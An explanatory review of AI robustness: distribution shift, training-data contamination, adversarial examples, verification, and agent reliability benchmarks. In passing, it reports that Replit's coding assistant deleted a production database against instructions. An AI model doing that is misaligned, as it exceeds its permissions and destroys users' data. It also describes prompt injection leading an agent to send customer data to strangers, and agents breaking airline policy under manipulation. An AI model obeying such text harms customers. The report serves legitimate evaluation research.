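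As written, the two categories overlap. Organisations must document which kind of robustness they are assessing, and two organisations could put the same test under different headings. The pass rule for performance drops compares in-domain with out-of-domain data, so it is unclear how to apply it to a shift that the tester has classed as in-domain. The committee could solve most of these problems by requiring testers to name the reference distribution for every shift.

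### When the training data come from the web

Someone can find out whether a hospital's archive contains portable X-rays by looking through it. Checking hundreds of millions of web pages is much harder, and an outsider can't do it if the developer keeps the data secret. The 2022 review of language research uses the term "assumed shift" for cases where researchers assume that training and test data differ without checking. Some couldn't check, because they tested models whose training data were not public.

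Researchers have studied the problem with CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text. Two common OOD tests for such models are ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions from Hendrycks and colleagues. Both sets differ from the photographs in ImageNet, but CLIP models are trained on web collections such as LAION-400M, which contain many sketches and paintings.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues removed the training images most similar to the test images and trained CLIP again. For every test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted any LAION image that was even more similar to the test image. The remaining web data were no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training set was. For the sketch test set, they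 deleted 8.3 million of about 200 million images.

Removing close matches to the sketches from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on them from 50.2% to 44.8%. In a separate run, doing the same for the renditions lowered accuracy on them from 72.9% to 69.5%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to get only about 14% of the sketches right. The researchers concluded that close matches could not explain most of CLIP's advantage.

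But deleting the closest matches left many other sketches in the training data. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, CLIP could still have learned from sketches of cats. The researchers knew this, and said they could not remove the whole domain because they did not know where it ended. It is unclear, for example, whether a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph counts as a sketch.

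A year later, some of the same researchers tried anyway in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether the images kept fine texture, and used 13,000 of them to train classifiers that sorted the rest. They found that at least 6.4% of the images in the earlier study's pruned data were renditions. They then trained CLIP models on different sets of 57 million images and tested them on the usual benchmarks after removing misplaced images from the benchmarks.

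| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

In the last row, adding renditions restored the accuracy even though the many ambiguous images that the strict filter had also removed were still missing. Without this result, the loss of those images might have explained the low score. Much of CLIP's apparent OOD robustness to renditions therefore came from training on renditions. CLIP did generalise a little, since 17.8% is far above chance.

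The two studies used different boundaries. The 2023 study removed individual images that were too similar to the test images, and the 2024 study removed a whole style. A claim that a model has "never seen the test data" could refer to either. The effect on accuracy was about 5 points for sketches in one study and 22 points for renditions in the other. *ImageNet-R* is OOD for a model trained on ImageNet photographs but largely in-distribution for CLIP, so a benchmark cannot be OOD by itself. *OODBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about newer vision-language models. A tester can't build an OOD set for them just by choosing new object categories, because nobody can list the categories they were trained on.

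### Language models and reworded test questions

Developers of language models usually search their training data for test questions and remove the matches. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for "semantic duplicates", training items worded differently from a test question but sufficient to teach a model to solve it. They could do this for Olmo 3 because its developers publish its training data. They searched 1% of the pretraining data and all of the later training data. They found duplicates for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a test of competitive programming, and for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

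They then measured the effect on MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. They split it in half and trained three models on 10,000 examples, either with no duplicates or with 500 reworded versions of questions from one half. The models trained with the reworded questions scored about 10 to 11 points higher on the other half, whose questions had no duplicates in the added data. A test question can therefore be new to a model and still be close to in-distribution.

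The researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, so the experiment shows what such contamination can do but does not show that Olmo 3's own MuSR score is inflated. They call the gains shallow because training on duplicates mostly did not help on related benchmarks. The evidence for this is weaker, because the benchmark they compared with MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28%, when guessing would score about 24%, and because duplicates of MBPP did improve scores on another programming test.

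One way to get a clear boundary is to train a model from scratch on restricted data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains on simple machine-written stories, which should contain no typing errors, then adds such errors to the test. Training data can also be restricted by date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931 and tested whether it could write Python, a language from decades later. Given example programs and 100 attempts per problem, it solved a few problems. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign to turn an encoder into a decoder.

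Even with a cutoff date, later information can get into the training data. The model had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, probably from modern introductions to old books or from misdated documents. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 2,344 historical events for *A Language Model from 1913*, partly to check whether their own model had learned about events after its cutoff.

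For a chatbot, the inputs are only part of what can change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges in the distribution that a language-model benchmark defines. A model might do well on medical exam questions that resemble its training data, then do badly when a patient mentions the important symptom in the eighth message, even if every sentence in that conversation also resembles that data.

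Spiesberger and colleagues also consider whether this matters if developers can bring all common tasks into the training distribution. It may not matter much to someone who uses a model only for those tasks. But a high score is still a poor guide to how the model will do on an uncommon task, which is often what people want to learn from OOD scores.

### Should a system handle OOD inputs or refuse them?

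The ISO/IEC draft allows a developer to measure how well the recogniser copes with Austrian German, or how well it detects unfamiliar speech so that an operator can take over. The draft calls detection followed by operator takeover an organisational way of achieving robustness.

In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) separate robustness from the handling of out-of-distribution (OOD) data. They ask developers to set an "application boundary", which specifies how much disturbance the system should be able to handle. Robustness covers only inputs inside this boundary. The catalogue defines OOD data as inputs outside the application domain that were not part of the original problem, and puts them in a separate risk area called "intercepting errors". One example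 is a voice assistant that interprets speech in a language it was not built for as an order for a product. Another is a drone built for open country but flown between tall buildings.

A recogniser that transcribes Austrian German well but cannot detect it would have good OOD robustness under the draft. Under the catalogue, its developer would have to extend the boundary to include Austrian German or justify the lack of a detector. A recogniser that detects Austrian callers and passes them to a person could count as robust under the draft, but this would count as interception under the catalogue. The changed mix of men and women would not be OOD under the catalogue, because every speaker is still inside the application domain.

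The catalogue's separation is clearer, since a buyer needs to know whether a system will do the work or hand it back. Which behaviour is better depends on how serious a mistake would be and how good the detector is. Suppose 200 of 10,000 callers are Austrian and the rest are German, and a detector flags 90% of the Austrians and 5% of the Germans. It sends 180 Austrians and 490 Germans to an operator. If the recogniser would have understood 70% of those Austrians, the detector prevents 54 errors and hands over 616 calls that may not have needed an operator (126 Austrian and up to 490 German). That trade-off is bad for a cinema's booking line but perhaps good for an emergency service. The Thai clinics had a similar problem when the eye-screening system rejected more than a fifth of their images.

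Developers also have to test the detector on inputs they did not anticipate. The catalogue suggests splitting the data into structurally different parts, treating one part as outside the domain, retraining the system on the rest and checking whether the detector flags the part left out. This is a better test than random noise, which is easy to recognise, but unanticipated inputs may be unlike any of the existing data.

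Refusing unusual inputs doesn't catch every shift. When the proportion of women changes, no individual recording is unusual, so a monitor has to compare whole batches, and even then it can miss the change. In Roschewitz and colleagues' chest X-ray experiments, a monitor that compared the classifier's outputs detected fewer than 5% of changes in the mix of male and female patients. Monitors that compared features of the images generally did better. With concept shift, the inputs may look exactly as before, as "it doesn't run" does in both kinds of review, and the developer may only discover the change by checking the system's answers against new correct answers.

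## Can a system be robust to every small change in its input?

Many researchers define robustness one input at a time. For example, a classifier is robust on a given X-ray if a small change to the image leaves its answer unchanged. Much of their interest comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. In a well-known case, a small sticker on a stop sign caused image classifiers to label it as a speed limit sign.

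Researchers define a "small" change by choosing a distance d(s, s′) between two inputs and a maximum distance, the radius ε. For images, the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L0 distance is the number of values that changed. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L∞ radius of 8/255 allows every value to change by up to about 0.03.

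A classifier f is locally robust at an input s if

f(s′) = f(s) for every allowed s′ with d(s, s′) < ε

A system is globally robust if, for every allowed input s, its answer stays the same for all inputs within ε of s. The allowed inputs are usually the realistic ones, since few people need a stable answer on random pixels. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the target is the answer, the domain is everything within ε of the input, and the tolerance is zero. The definition doesn't require the answer to be correct, so a program that always outputs "no pneumonia" also meets it.

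### A chain of neighbouring inputs

Suppose a number from 0 to 1 summarises each patient's X-ray, the classifier labels the X-ray "pneumonia" if the number is above 0.5, and ε is 0.1. The inputs 0.46 and 0.54 are neighbours because they are 0.08 apart, but the classifier labels them differently, so it is not locally robust at either input.

Moving the boundary doesn't make a classifier globally robust. Suppose a globally robust classifier outputs "pneumonia" at 0.94. It must then output "pneumonia" at 0.86, which is within 0.1. By the same reasoning, it must also output "pneumonia" at 0.78, at 0.70, and so on down to the healthiest patient.

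Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that this happens in general. The theorem assumes a fixed radius ε and a path-connected input space, meaning that a continuous path of allowed inputs joins any two allowed inputs. Any globally robust behaviour then appears on every input or on none. If a model shows the behaviour on an input s, a path from s to any other input s′ can be cut into steps shorter than ε. Robustness preserves the behaviour at each step, so the model also shows it on s′. The proof works for any positive ε, since a smaller radius only requires more steps.

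The assumption that the input space is connected is the easiest to question. If no patient ever scored between 0.44 and 0.56, the classifier would be globally robust, because the nearest patients on either side of the gap would be 0.12 apart. Hornischer claims only "some intuitive plausibility" for connectedness in realistic images. It seems likely for X-rays, since pneumonia clears up gradually. Digital images can't change continuously, but the proof needs only a chain of neighbours between any two inputs.

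A classifier can still be robust at most inputs, although the theorem rules out robustness at every input. If patients are spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 20% are within 0.1 of the boundary, but only 2% are within 0.01. A tester can therefore report the share of inputs at which a classifier is locally robust.

### Four principles that imply triviality

Hornischer's main result needs neither a distance nor a connected input space. It leaves "trustworthy" and "relevantly similar" undefined and assumes four things about them:

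- Factivity: if a model shows a behaviour robustly on an input, it shows that behaviour there.
- Robustness: if a model shows a trustworthy behaviour on an input, it also shows it on all relevantly similar inputs.
- Countermodels: if a trustworthy behaviour is missing on some input, there is an input on which it is robustly missing. A model that can be trusted to recognise the digit 7 should, for example, robustly not see a 7 in a completely black image.
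- Moore-closure: if a behaviour is trustworthy, it is also trustworthy that the model can't easily be tricked into it. (The name comes from the philosopher's puzzle about sentences such as "it is raining, but I don't know it".)

Together these imply that a trustworthy behaviour has no decision boundary, meaning that if a model shows it on one input similar to s, it shows it on every input similar to s.

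The proof adapts Fitch's lemma, a result about knowledge. Suppose a model doesn't output "7" on some input but does on a similar one, so it can be tricked on the first input. By Moore-closure, "can't be tricked into 7" is a trustworthy behaviour, and it is missing on this input. By Countermodels, there must be an input t where it is robustly missing, so the model can be tricked at t and at every input similar to t. But a model can be tricked only where it doesn't already output "7", so it doesn't output "7" on any input similar to t. Then no similar input could trick it at t, which is a contradiction.

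### Uniform, non-uniform and probabilistic robustness

Hornischer compares three definitions of robustness to see which principle each does not satisfy. The table applies them to the classifier that outputs "pneumonia" above 0.5. Its results for the probabilistic definition assume that neighbours are drawn evenly from within 0.1 of the input.

| Definition | The answer at an input is robust if | "Pneumonia" answers that fail |
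|---|---|---|
| Uniform | All inputs within 0.1 get the same answer | Those below 0.60 |
| Non-uniform | All inputs within some distance, however small, get the same answer | None |
| Probabilistic | More than 70% of nearby inputs get the same answer | Those up to 0.54 |

Uniform robustness is the definition with a fixed radius. It satisfies all four principles if "trustworthy" just means "robust", so the trivial result applies to it. That result is harmless where wide gaps separate the classes, but Hornischer considers uniform robustness too strong for most tasks.

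Non-uniform robustness lets the radius shrink near the boundary. The radius can be 0.04 at 0.54 and 0.0001 at 0.5001. This definition does not satisfy Countermodels, because the classifier can be tricked into "pneumonia" only at 0.5 itself, and a property that holds at a single point cannot hold robustly. Its drawback is that almost every classifier passes. A typical neural network's score changes continuously with the image, so if it outputs "stop sign" only when the score is above 0.9, each such image can change by some small amount without changing the output. The network that a sticker can fool would therefore also count as robust.

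Hornischer finds probabilistic robustness the most promising version, though still in need of work. It can also avoid triviality by giving up Countermodels, and it satisfies only a weaker form of Factivity, since a behaviour can be likely near an input without occurring on it. The definition suits random noise better than attacks, because an attacker will look for the minority of nearby inputs that get a different answer. As the table shows, it narrows the problem at the boundary but doesn't remove it. Hornischer's example of a non-trivial behaviour that satisfies the definition has only two possible states, so it proves that triviality is avoidable but not that useful classifiers would avoid it.

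For testing, it seems better to keep the fixed radius but not require every input to pass. Another option is to let the classifier answer "unsure" between 0.45 and 0.55. "Pneumonia" would still not be globally robust, because 0.56 and 0.54 would get different answers. But no two neighbours would get opposite diagnoses, and if patients are evenly spread, about a tenth of them would be sent to a radiologist.

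### When the answer should change

If the patient at 0.46 is healthy and the patient at 0.54 is ill, a classifier that gives both the same answer is wrong about one of them. Its output should stay the same only when the correct answer does.

The ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods partly allows for this by separating stability from sensitivity. Stability means that the output stays the same under a specified perturbation. One of the draft's tests swaps neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors and checks whether the output changes. Sensitivity allows the output to change within limits. If a tester adds a positive phrase to a review, a program that rates its sentiment should become more confident that the review is positive, or at least not much less confident. For both properties, the tester calculates the share of cases that fail and compares it with a threshold set in advance.

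The series does not use "sensitivity" consistently. In the earlier part on formal methods, ISO/IEC (2023) defines it as the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change, so a high value means large changes, whereas in the draft it is the ability to keep changes within limits. A note in the 2023 standard adds that a more sensitive network is "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative". That contradicts the definition it is attached to and looks like an editing mistake, because the 2022 draft described sensitivity as "responding to change when input change is informative". (Neither meaning has anything to do with sensitivity in medicine.)

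A model can fail by being too stable. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) calls an input an invariance-based adversarial example if it has been changed enough to alter the correct answer but the model's answer stays the same. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made such examples from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They could turn a 3 into something people read as a 5 by changing about 20 pixels.

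The researchers tested a network with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the test images, it would give the correct original label however anyone changed the pixels, as long as no value moved by more than 0.4. They altered 100 images automatically within that limit and asked people to label them. The network gave the original label for 96% of the altered images but agreed with people on only 63%. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, the network agreed with people on 12%. The proof was correct, but the limit was large enough to allow changes that turned one digit into another.

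Choosing a better radius only partly solves this. For any simple distance, some harmless changes are larger than some changes that alter the correct answer, so a radius large enough to include every harmless change also includes some that alter the answer. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance without this defect is as hard as solving the classification task, because such a distance would let one classify any image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

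The evidence is strongest for MNIST, where a change of 0.4 is nearly half the range from black to white. Tests on colour photographs usually use a radius of 4/255 or 8/255, and the paper cites work in which people began to misread small photographs at about 25/255. The usual certificates for photographs are therefore less likely to cover images whose correct label has changed. But in the MNIST experiments, even networks trained with a radius below 0.1 did worse on the altered digits than an ordinary network, so a small radius does not fully avoid the problem.

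Language models can also fail to respond to changes that matter. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) swapped a key word in each of 50 programming problems, for example "max" for "min", and ran the models' programs on the original problems' tests. A program written for the new problem should normally fail those tests, but only 54% did. The share of programs that reflected the change may be even lower, because some will have failed through ordinary mistakes. When the study deleted most of the problem description but left a descriptive function name, about 85% of programs still passed, which suggests that the models were recalling familiar problems.

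*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports similar behaviour on 149 variants of classic puzzles, where models often gave the stock solution although the correct answer had changed. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), models applied memorised methods to mathematics problems that had been altered so that those methods no longer suited them. All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are probably out of date. The studies still show why a test suite needs edits that change the correct answer as well as edits that don't, since a model that ignored every edit would get a perfect score on a test with only typing errors and harmless rewording.

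### Does robustness cost accuracy?

The usual defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which developers alter training inputs to fool the model and teach it the correct answers to them. By 2019, researchers had reported that this lowered accuracy on unaltered inputs. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) summarises later theoretical work, in which researchers established precisely how robustness trades off against accuracy in linear models and found that extra unlabelled data can improve robustness.

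The loss of accuracy on unaltered images has shrunk since then but has not disappeared. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image models, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary models. Across four standard tests, the robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model got 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of attacked images right, while the best ordinary model got 99.5% of unaltered images right.

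Two robust models beat their matched baselines, each by about 0.4 points, but neither result is good evidence that a model can be made robust without losing performance. One baseline came from a related architecture because Bunzel had no figure for the same architecture. The other came from an older training recipe, although a better one was available.

So far, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness has been proved for some simple models and is a persistent pattern in practice for image networks. None of this proves that it is unavoidable for real images. Hornischer's theorem doesn't prove it either, because it concerns inputs near a decision boundary, and a clear photograph of a lorry may be far from any image that a person would call a cat. A buyer should ask for the accuracy of a comparable ordinary model as well as the robust model's two scores.

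### What formal verification can prove

Testing can find an adversarial example, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Formal verification can settle the question mathematically for a whole range of inputs at once. The ISO/IEC standard on formal methods describes three steps: writing the network as a mathematical model, stating the requirement precisely, and running a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

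Suppose a very small network computes the score 3x₁ − 2x₂ and flags an image if the score is above 0.5. For an image with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, if each value can move by up to 0.1, the lowest possible score is 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.9. The network will therefore flag every image in that range, and one calculation has covered infinitely many inputs. In a network with many layers, a tool has to estimate such bounds layer by layer, and they become looser. If the lower bound falls below 0.5, the result doesn't yet show whether a real failure exists, so the tool may split the range into smaller pieces and repeat the calculation until the question is settled or time runs out.

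Most proofs are local. In the standard's example, a network correctly labels a photograph as a car and must give the same label when someone rotates the photograph by up to 5 degrees. A proof covers only that photograph and those rotations. If a developer proves the property for 950 of 1,000 test photographs, the 95% is still only a statistical estimate of how often it holds for new photographs.

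A global proof covers all possible inputs in a stated range. According to the standard, this is more practical where each input has a clear meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, because engineers can specify the valid values. Under a sensible global requirement, the output need not be the same for every input. For example, the requirement might be that the system gives a warning whenever another aircraft is within a certain distance. Hornischer's theorem doesn't rule out such a requirement.

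Network size is the main practical limit on verification. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the networks that competing tools were asked to verify. The collision-avoidance networks had five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, and the sentence-classification networks had about 4,000 parameters. One image-classification benchmark used vision transformers, which share the basic design of large language models, but these had at most 76,000 parameters and classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The tools had 100 seconds per image to check changes of up to 1/255. Another benchmark used an image network with 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks changed only a single pixel. A network's inclusion in the competition also doesn't mean that any tool could verify it.

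When a full proof is out of reach, verification and adversarial testing can still narrow down the size of the smallest change that alters a model's answer. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) explains that verification gives a lower bound on this size and adversarial testing gives an upper bound. If a tool proves that no change below 0.01 alters the answer and an attack succeeds at 0.03, the smallest change that alters it is between the two. Random sampling can estimate how common such changes are, but according to the ISO/IEC draft, sampling methods do not give the guarantees of a proof.

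## How are reliability and robustness measured in language models and agents?

Language models are too large for the proofs of robustness that work on small networks, and the same model can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Testers therefore run a model repeatedly, reword its instructions and count how often it still succeeds. This testing matters most for agents, which are language models that use tools such as web browsers and databases to carry out multi-step tasks. An agent with a high average success rate can still do serious damage when it fails. For example, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

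*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides agent reliability into four parts, based on concerns that recur when engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors, cars and other systems whose failures can kill people. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task in the same conditions. Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change. Predictability is whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and safety is how bad its failures are.

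Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness as one part of reliability. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) does too, but it makes fault tolerance a separate part. When an agent gives up because a tool has stopped responding, Rabanser and colleagues count this as a lack of robustness, while Gupta counts it as a lack of fault tolerance.

### Fifteen models, two benchmarks and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers who want to change bookings or get refunds, and it succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. The researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other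 24.

Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers turned off the models' deliberate randomness where they could, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They also ran the tasks with five reworded versions of each instruction, with changed data formats, and with tool faults injected at a probability of 0.2. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and another language model checked its actions for rule violations.

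The team's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, scores each metric from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The ranges below are for averages over the two benchmarks.

| Part | Metric | What it measures | Lowest to highest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Action types | Whether runs use the same kinds of action | 0.77–0.90 |
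| | Action order | Whether runs take those actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Whether cost, time and number of calls stay similar | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats and tool interfaces change | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompts | Accuracy kept when someone rewords the task | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
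| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination combined | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are | 0.39–0.88 |

Overall reliability is the average of the consistency score, the robustness score and the Brier score. It excludes safety, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a high average.

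Between runs, agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. A coding agent might always read files, edit them and run tests, but in a different order each time, which makes its work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

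### How the consistency score works

If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, the variance of its results is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Outcome consistency is 1 minus the variance as a share of that maximum:

1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

A success rate of 1 gives a score of 1, a rate of 0.8 gives 0.36, and a rate of 0.5 gives 0. A rate of 0 also gives 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Such an agent is still unreliable in the engineering sense, since it never performs as required.

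Two agents with the same accuracy can have very different reliability scores. For example, agent A might always solve the same 80 of 100 tasks and always fail the other 20, while agent B has an 80% chance of solving each task on each run.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| Share of tasks solved in all five runs | 80% | 33% |
| Share of tasks solved at least once in five runs | 80% | Over 99.9% |

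If its runs are independent, agent B has a 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 chance of succeeding in all five runs and a 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.9997 chance of succeeding at least once. Researchers write these measures as pass^k and pass@k, where k is the number of runs. B is the better choice for a programmer who can check each answer and try again. An airline that lets an agent pay refunds without review would probably prefer A, because it can find out which 20 tasks A fails and give those to staff.

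The score also depends on the number of runs. On a task with a true success rate of 0.5, an agent will sometimes pass or fail all its runs by luck, so its expected score is 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three. The formula in the preprint, which Princeton's *Methodology* page also gave, scored every task with mixed results as 0, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. It accidentally measured the share of tasks on which all runs agreed, which is cruder than the corrected score but easier to interpret.

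### A weak agent with high scores

The problem with consistent failure shows up in the real results. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages give these scores on τ-bench:

| | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 0.979 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 0.922 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 0.973 | 0.89 |

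Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, solves about a quarter as many tasks as GPT-5.5 but is almost as consistent and slightly more robust. These figures fit three runs per task, not the five in the paper, because 79.5% is 62 successes out of 78, or three runs of 26 tasks. With three runs, a task with mixed results scores 0.11, so the three consistency scores correspond to mixed results on 7, 6 and 5 tasks. Differences of one or two tasks could easily be due to chance.

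Claude 3 Haiku's 16 successes included at least one on each of the 7 tasks where its results were mixed. There were therefore at most 3 tasks it solved every time and at least 16 it failed every time, so most of its consistent results were failures.

### Robustness as a ratio

Each of the three robustness scores compares accuracy under changed conditions with baseline accuracy:

min(changed accuracy / baseline accuracy, 1)

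The cap at 1 keeps an improvement from counting as a failure. But, as with the image classifiers, the ratio doesn't show how accurate the agent was originally, and new successes can offset new failures. Chance can also lower the score. When a change has no real effect, some agents will still do slightly better and others slightly worse, and the cap removes only the gains.

Most agents scored close to 1 for faults and for changes in the environment. The fault test was milder than its fault probability of 0.2 suggests, because in the paper's pseudocode the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. An agent would therefore see a failure on only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), and would have about a 19% chance of seeing any failure in a task with ten calls. The environment test made changes such as replacing "14:00:00"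 with "2:00 PM", and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it covered only some of the changes that agents encounter in use.

The agents differed more in how well they handled rewording. The reworded versions imitated hurried users, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments, but kept all the information. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues' explanation is that an airline agent in τ-bench has only a few valid actions, whereas an agent that slightly misreads a GAIA question may start a different web search.

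The study covers natural variation and accidental faults but deliberately leaves out attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or document it will read. An agent could therefore score 1.00 on all three robustness metrics and still obey a hidden instruction to send customer data to a stranger. The study's safety checks on τ-bench do cover some manipulation. They flag an agent that breaks airline policy after an emotional appeal or a false claim of authority.

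Leaving attacks out is reasonable for a study of ordinary failures, but "robust" then means much less than it does in research on adversarial examples. The score here is an average over changes that were not chosen to make the agent fail, whereas in adversarial research a single successful change shows that a classifier is not robust at an input.

### Confidence and harm

Recent models are much better calibrated, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where it fell for some of the newest models. An agent can be well calibrated without helping users find its mistakes. If it succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time, its calibration is perfect but its discrimination is 0.5, the same as guessing.

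That agent's Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, would be 0.79. If it succeeded on 95% of tasks and always reported 95% confidence, the score would be 0.95, although it would be no better at spotting its failures. The score therefore depends on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it.

Recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but that is hard to reconcile with their dashboard, where 10 of the 15 agents have a harm score of 0.50 or less. For those agents, the worst violation on each task that had one was, on average, of at least medium severity. A language model made these judgements, which the researchers list as a limitation.

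### Are agents becoming more reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its overall reliability as 0.79 on GAIA and 0.89 on τ-bench.

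The slow progress is partly due to how the score is calculated. Weak agents start with high scores because the score rewards consistent failure and because they have little accuracy to lose in the robustness ratios. A customer would care more about how many tasks an agent solves in every run. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.5 solved at least 18 of the 26 τ-bench tasks in all three runs, compared with at most 3 for Claude 3 Haiku. That is a large gain in reliability in the ordinary sense, although outcome consistency rose only from 0.76 to 0.83. The findings for single metrics, such as the lack of progress in discrimination on GAIA, are more informative than the overall trend.

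Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy, even as models become more capable. They accept that a model with perfect accuracy would also be reliable, since it would always succeed and could always report full confidence. But they note that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep building harder benchmarks. Until models reach perfect accuracy, two agents with equal accuracy can differ as much as A and B do above. They add that an agent can do well on a benchmark and much worse after small changes to the input. This can happen even to an agent that scores 100%, since a perfect score on one wording of each task does not guarantee success on another.

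They also consider the objection that reliability is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but useless. They answer that users can weight each metric to suit their purpose. This seems right, but it is also a reason not to rely on the overall average.

### Measuring reliability without redefining it

Rabanser and colleagues call their metrics a "working operationalization" of reliability, meaning a set of things that researchers can measure now while the theory develops. They do not claim to redefine reliability. In response to reviewers' comments, they considered a title that stressed measurement, but they kept the original because other papers already cited it.

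Calculating reliability in the engineering sense requires a definition of failure, a description of the demands on the system, and a specified range of conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that all three are unclear for agents. An agent can reach the right result by breaking a rule, it can receive requests that nobody anticipated, and the software around it keeps changing.

This is convincing for a general assistant but less so for an agent with a narrow job. An airline could define a failure as a wrong final state of its database, take the demands from its own records of customer requests, and specify which software the agent works with. It could then estimate the probability that the agent gets through a day without a failure, which none of the twelve metrics provides. For example, if the agent handled each of 100 requests correctly with a probability of 0.98, independently of the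 others, that probability would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

The four-part scheme is close to what engineers call dependability, which includes reliability and safety but also availability (whether the system is running when someone needs it) and maintainability (how easily someone can repair it). Rabanser and colleagues leave out those last two because they depend on the servers rather than the agent's behaviour. The Thai clinics' slow internet connections would therefore not have affected an eye-screening system's score under their scheme.

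### Easy questions, sixteen times in a row

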